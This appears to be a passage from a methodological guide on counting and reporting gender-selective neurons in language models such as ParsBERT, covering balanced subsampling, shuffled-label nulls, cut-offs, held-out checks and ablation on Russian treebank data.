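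Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty seemed to suppress selectivity in general rather than just move it from single units to combinations of units. The networks could still classify images using patterns spread across many units, none of which strongly preferred one class.

The experiment used image networks and changed how they learned, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it supports Basirat and colleagues' caution that a low count doesn't mean a model fails to encode a category.

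Ablation is also limited because several units can carry the same information. In addition, Leavitt and Morcos cite an earlier study of image networks in which removing class-selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, but not always for the classes those units preferred. A researcher who switches off ParsBERT's neuter neurons would therefore also need to measure the effect on masculine and feminine words.

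## How to report selective counts for unequal categories

Ablation belongs near the end of an analysis because the labels and the cut-off affect which neurons it tests. The table lists seven steps in the order a researcher would take them. Some are established practice, and others are recommendations that go beyond it.

| Step | Error it catches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the label counts | Categories that differ in language or part of speech as well as in gender | Recommendation |
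| 2. Repeat the count on balanced subsamples | Larger sampling errors for rare categories | Equal samples are established, matching by part of speech is a recommendation |
| 3. Shuffle the labels | A majority that the procedure produces by itself | Established for single scores, a recommendation for counts by category |
| 4. Vary the cut-off and the floor | A lead that exists at only one setting | Established |
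| 5. Use a second measure | A lead that comes from one measure's bias | Using several measures is established, choosing them for opposite biases is a recommendation |
| 6. Check the neurons on held-out text | Neurons that qualified by chance | Established |
| 7. Ablate the neurons | A claim about function that rests on activations alone | Established |

### Counting the labels

Researchers should report label counts by language and part of speech, because a single total per gender would hide that Russian supplies most of the neuter tokens and that hardly any of them are names. They should also give the treebank release, the number of unmarked tokens, and a note on whether the analysis dropped those tokens or kept them as a category. Tokens with two values, such as the Czech verbs that can be feminine or neuter, need the same note.

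Universal Dependencies publishes most of these numbers but doesn't specify the release for its Russian PUD statistics, so researchers should count the labels in their own copy of the files. For ParsBERT, they should also report the share of words that the tokenizer replaced with the unknown token. If that share differs between genders, a neuron that responds to the token will look selective for one of them.

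These are the counts for Russian PUD, with the largest sample that has equal numbers of each gender:

| Part of speech | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter | Largest equal sample, per gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 2,205 | 1,523 | 1,162 | 1,162 |
| Adjectives | 439 | 507 | 328 | 328 |
| Proper nouns | 722 | 356 | 16 | 16 |
| Verbs | 440 | 221 | 150 | 150 |
| Pronouns | 164 | 66 | 215 | 66 |
| Determiners | 108 | 129 | 82 | 82 |
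| Auxiliaries | 74 | 32 | 49 | 32 |
| Numerals | 37 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 4,189 | 2,859 | 2,005 | 2,005 |

### Balanced subsamples

The usual way to balance a sample is undersampling, which *Long-Tailed Data Classification by Increasing and Decreasing Neurons During Training* (2025) describes as removing part of the majority class. Balancing all gendered tokens in Russian PUD leaves 2,005 tokens per gender, about two thirds of the data in total.

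However, equal totals don't make the genders comparable. The earlier neuron that responds to every gendered pronoun would still look selective for neuter, because a random draw keeps each gender's mix of parts of speech. Drawing equal numbers within each part of speech solves this. With proper nouns excluded, this method leaves 1,823 tokens per gender, including 66 pronouns. The pronoun neuron is then equally active for all three genders and has the highest possible LAPE.

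The best main sample contains only nouns, with up to 1,162 tokens per gender. Even in equal numbers, the pronouns in each gender are different words, since the feminine ones are all forms of *ona* (she) while the neuter ones include *èto* (this) and *čto* (what). The explanation based on varied meaning also concerns nouns.

The researcher should leave out proper nouns because they allow only 16 tokens per gender. If each of ParsBERT's 9,216 neurons were on for 30 percent of the tokens of every gender, about 66 neurons would be on for at least ten of the 16 neuter names by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly requires at least eight independent groups of matched pairs for its permutation test and records smaller cases as not testable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted 100 distinct word forms per category, so sixteen names would fail their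 rule. "Not testable" is a better entry than zero, which readers could take as evidence that no neuron prefers neuter names.

A study that pools languages should also match the number of examples per category within each language. Arabic, French and Hindi then drop out of the three-way gender comparison because they have no neuter, and English contributes at most 79 pronouns per gender, so almost all the data comes from German and Russian.

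A single draw can be unrepresentative, so the researcher should repeat the count on, say, 100 draws and report the average and range. That range understates the uncertainty about neuter, because every draw of 1,162 nouns per gender contains all the neuter nouns and only the masculine and feminine ones change. Resampling whole sentences before each draw lets the neuter nouns vary too.

### Discarding or reweighting

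Balancing discards 1,043 masculine and 361 feminine nouns in each draw, which reduces precision. For a neuron that is on for 30 percent of tokens, cutting the masculine sample from 4,189 to 2,005 raises the standard error of the difference between masculine and neuter from 1.24 to 1.45 percentage points. Each draw also misses some of the rarer masculine words, though repeated draws recover many of them.

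Reweighting keeps every token but gives less weight to tokens from common groups. It is the better choice for estimating how strongly a known neuron prefers neuter, because the extra masculine tokens still make the masculine average more precise. But it works poorly when searching thousands of neurons, because it doesn't reduce the noise in the rare category, so neuter will still be overrepresented among the extreme scores by chance.

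For LAPE, giving each gender the same total weight changes nothing, since each activation probability already comes from one gender's tokens. Weights can correct for the mix of parts of speech within a gender, but this can add noise. To give each gender the mix of the whole treebank, the 16 neuter names would have to make up 12 percent of the neuter total, so each would count about 15 times. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is:

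effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives about 750, so an estimate from the 2,005 weighted neuter tokens would be only as precise as one from 750 unweighted tokens, and the standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.7 points. Dropping the names avoids most of this loss of precision.

### Control tasks

Control tasks, the random-label tests that Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes, are the forerunner of the shuffled baseline. Each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so if "dog" is labeled an adverb, it has that label in every sentence.

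Subtracting the result on random labels can reverse a comparison. In ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy from the first layer and 96.6 percent from the second. But the probe did much worse on random labels when it used the second layer, so that layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise. Subtracting the counts obtained with shuffled labels could likewise reverse which of two genders has more selective neurons.

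Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects to giving each word one fixed random label. A control task labels "love" the same way every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. This hardly matters for the gender of Russian nouns, because each of the 1,903 nouns in PUD has a single gender.

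The probing method introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Representations carry information about which word is which, and this helps.

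Although this is a problem for attributing success on random labels to the probe alone, it helps when counting selective neurons. A neuron that responds to a few particular words can look like a gender neuron, and a good null should include such neurons.

### Building the permutation null

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a shuffled-label null to test whether the fitting procedure produces the same effect without the information of interest. LAPE has no probe to train, so shuffled labels test the counting procedure instead.

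The shuffle should keep labels within each language. The earlier neuron looks neuter because it responds mostly to Russian. Shuffling labels across Russian, English and French would bring its activation probabilities for all three genders to about 0.28, and the null would exclude it. Shuffling within each language leaves those probabilities almost unchanged, because Russian still supplies most of the neuter labels, so the null includes neurons that look neuter only because they respond to Russian. Shuffling within parts of speech does the same for pronoun neurons. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) applies this principle to another confound by shuffling category labels only among words of similar length.

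The researcher should also shuffle gender labels by dictionary word, not by token. Suppose a neuron is active only for *vremja* (time), one of the most common neuter nouns in the treebank. Shuffling by token will make *vremja* masculine in some sentences and feminine in others, so the neuron will no longer look selective. If the word keeps one random gender throughout, the neuron will look perfectly selective for that gender, as it did for neuter with the real labels.

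*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four ways of building a null distribution for the match between brain activity and speech. Shuffling individual moments of the signal removes the similarity between neighbouring moments. This method gave by far the narrowest null distribution, which made ordinary results look significant.

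Some words are more common than others, so shuffling genders by word can change the number of tokens per gender. Swapping genders only among words of similar frequency keeps those numbers close to the originals. *Dominant activities of fear engram cells in the dorsal dentate gyrus*, a study of mice, deals with a similar problem by shuffling periods of behaviour while keeping their lengths fixed, so the null reflects how much time the animals spent in each state.

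Starting with nouns is simplest, because an adjective or verb takes its gender from another word. A realistic shuffle that included them would have to give each noun a new gender and change every word that agrees with it to match.

Each shuffle must go through the whole procedure, from scoring to assignment. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), for example, tests whether a direction inside a language model orders 75 social roles by scale, from individuals to large institutions. The evidence for the order was strong when the study shuffled labels along the direction it had already found, but weaker when it rebuilt the direction after every shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) also repeats the choice of settings in each of 1,000 permutations in one of its tests.

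A fixed chance level is poorly suited to comparing selective counts across unequal categories. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, a study of the human brain, tests whether the share of selected neurons exceeds 5 percent. This test can show that a brain area has more selective neurons than chance would produce, but not how chance would distribute them among categories of different sizes.

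### Reading the excess over the null

Suppose a researcher finds 100 gender-selective neurons in the full Russian treebank and gets these invented results:

| | Neuter | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Average with shuffled labels | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Excess | +15 | −7 | −8 |

Neuter has a majority even when the labels are meaningless, so the majority alone is not evidence of a preference. The excess of 15 is what needs explaining. A count of 70 would be unusual if neuter got between 46 and 64 neurons in 95 percent of the shuffles, but not if it got between 38 and 72.

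The p-value, as *The Granularity Axis* calculates it, is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that reach the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles give neuter at least 70 neurons, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005. This assumes that the researcher chose to test neuter in advance. If the researcher chose neuter only because it had the most neurons, a fair test compares its 70 neurons with the largest count in each shuffle, whichever gender has it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for features of a language model. The largest difference in average activation was 31.55 with the real labels, while the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43 across 200 shuffles.

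If the researcher always selects the lowest 1 percent of LAPE scores, the real and shuffled counts have the same total, so the excesses must add up to zero. The excess of 15 for neuter therefore doesn't mean that the network has 15 genuine neuter neurons, and masculine can have a negative excess even if all 18 of its neurons are genuine.

A second null avoids this by fixing the cut-off score instead of the percentage. Suppose the real cut-off falls at a LAPE of 0.90, and only 10 neurons score that low after an average shuffle: 5.5 for neuter, 2.5 for masculine and 2 for feminine. Subtracting these from the real counts leaves excesses of 64.5, 15.5 and 10, so chance explains little of the count for any gender, and neuter has 72 percent of the excess. If 95 neurons score that low after an average shuffle, chance could explain nearly the whole count. A study should report both nulls, because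 the first tests how the neurons divide among the genders and the second tests whether there are more of them than expected by chance.

It also helps to summarise how uneven the counts are. With s for each category's share of the selective neurons, the effective number of categories is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective number = exp(−(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂ + … + sₙ log sₙ))

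The effective number of genders is the exponential of the entropy of their shares. It is 3 if three genders have equal counts and 1 if one gender has them all. For shares of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, the entropy is 0.81 and the effective number is about 2.3. The shuffled counts give 2.7, so the real counts are more concentrated than the shuffled ones.

Reporting the effective number of categories is a recommendation rather than established practice. It makes properties with different numbers of categories easier to compare. The six languages in BLOOM, for example, have an effective number of 4.6, although Indonesian has 47 percent of the neurons. Because the effective number doesn't identify the dominant category, it should be reported alongside the shares.

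### Other cut-offs and a second measure

The researcher should repeat the real and shuffled counts at several cut-offs and plot each gender's share of the real counts beside its share of the shuffled counts. In ParsBERT, the lowest 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of scores would select about 46, 92, 184, 461 and 922 neurons before any floor is applied. Shares are more useful than counts here because a looser cut-off adds neurons to almost every category.

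*Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization* is a good example of reporting counts at several cut-offs. The researchers called a cell category-selective if its index exceeded 0.10, a value that cells had rarely reached before the mice learned the categories. They repeated the count at 0.07, 0.15 and 0.20. The fraction of selective cells changed, but the other results were similar. Among LAPE studies, Gurgurov and colleagues also repeated their analysis at five cut-offs.

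Varying the floor can also test the explanation from varied meaning. If neuter leads only when the floor is below 0.10, its majority comes from neurons that each respond to a small share of neuter nouns, as that explanation predicts. If neuter still leads at a floor of 0.50, many of the neurons must respond to neuter nouns in general.

The ParsBERT counts should also be repeated using each neuron's median on the balanced sample, instead of zero, as the value above which it counts as on. Adding a constant to a neuron's values would then not change the result. Each neuron would also be on for about half of the tokens, so a separate floor would matter much less.

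All the settings belong in the report, including those where neuter does badly. If the researcher needs a single setting for later tests, they should choose it using separate data. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for emotion-sensitive neurons, used a validation set to choose the number of neurons from five options between 32 and 512, then kept that number fixed.

The second measure should have a different bias from the first. On the full Russian treebank, sampling error in LAPE favours neuter, the rarest gender, while correlation favours masculine, the most frequent. If neuter has the most selective neurons on both measures, label frequency is an unlikely explanation. If the measures disagree, the counts from the balanced sample are more reliable.

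*FearCaut-Qwen* combines several measures into one ranking with a Borda count, which adds up each neuron's positions in the separate rankings. A combined ranking is useful for choosing neurons to alter, but it would hide any difference between the measures in which gender has more selective neurons. Researchers should therefore report the counts for each measure separately.

The overlap method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* separates neurons for a single language from neurons for several. Applying it to gender would show how many neuter neurons also respond to masculine or feminine words.

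### Held-out text and ablation

A neuron that qualified by chance will usually lose its preference on new text, so researchers can check for such neurons by selecting on one part of the data and testing on the rest. You et al. split their sentences this way, and Antverg and Belinkov calculated each category's average activation on training text before changing neurons on test text.

The split should come before any balancing. *Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (2026) creates extra examples of rare classes only in its training data, so that none end up in the test data. In PUD, all translations of a sentence should go into the same half, or the test text will repeat the content of the selection text. A stricter test would also keep each noun in only one half, or a neuron that responds only to *vremja* would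 pass easily.

Some neurons selected by chance will still pass the held-out test. If none of the 70 neuter neurons in the invented example had a real preference, about 23 would respond most to neuter on a balanced held-out sample, because each gender has one chance in three of coming first. A study should therefore compare the number of neurons that pass with this baseline. Held-out text can't reveal confounding, since a neuron that responds to Cyrillic letters will do so in both halves of the data.

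Splitting the treebank also leaves only about 580 neuter nouns in each half, which raises the standard error for a neuron that is on for 30 percent of tokens to 1.9 percentage points. Testing on a separate Russian treebank would avoid this loss of data and show whether the result depends on PUD's news and Wikipedia sentences.

Even neurons that pass every check may have no effect on the model's output. Before writing that the model uses these neurons to "process" or "encode" neuter, a researcher should change them and measure the effect on all three genders. As a control, the researcher should do the same with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

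Setting neurons to zero is often a weak test. In most of their comparisons, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 of multilingual BERT to zero without affecting its predictions. Replacing a neuron's value with its average for another gender is more informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* similarly replaces a neuron's value with one estimated from the other languages, because its measure does not treat zero as special.

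Even changing the neuter neurons in ParsBERT would not settle what they do. The model learned to predict Persian words, so it has no Russian gender agreement to disrupt. The change might show that the neurons help it distinguish people from things in Persian, but that is a different function from gender agreement. Claims about gender in this model should therefore be limited to selectivity.

### Wording for three outcomes

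The wording should follow from what happens to the majority on the balanced sample. All the numbers in these model sentences are invented.

If the dominance survives:

On this Russian text, with 1,162 nouns per gender, 68 percent of ParsBERT's selective neurons are selective for neuter, compared with an average of 34 percent when the labels are shuffled (95 percent of shuffles give between 25 and 43 percent). Neuter also has the most selective neurons at every cut-off from 0.5 to 10 percent and on held-out sentences.

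These sentences make no claim about the cause or about what the model prefers.

If it shrinks:

> Neuter's share of the selective neurons falls from 70 percent on the full treebank to 46 percent on balanced nouns. Shuffling the labels on the balanced nouns gives neuter an average share of 34 percent, with 95 percent of shuffles between 25 and 43 percent. Neuter still leads by more than chance would explain, but most of its original lead depended on unequal label frequencies or on words other than nouns.

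The second sentence includes two causes because moving from all tokens to balanced nouns both restricts the tokens to nouns and balances the classes. Counting selective neurons on all the nouns, without balancing, would separate the two effects.

If it vanishes:

> Neuter has 70 percent of the selective neurons on the full treebank but 35 percent on balanced nouns, about the same as with shuffled labels. The 70 percent share is therefore not evidence that ParsBERT has more neurons for neuter nouns. The balanced test could reliably detect a share of 45 percent or more, so neuter may still have a smaller lead.

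It is useful to report the smallest share of neuter neurons that the procedure can detect, because a balanced sample has fewer tokens and can miss a real difference. The researcher can find this share by adding artificial neuter neurons to the data until the procedure reliably reports a neuter lead. Without it, "we found no neuter majority" could just mean that the sample was too small.
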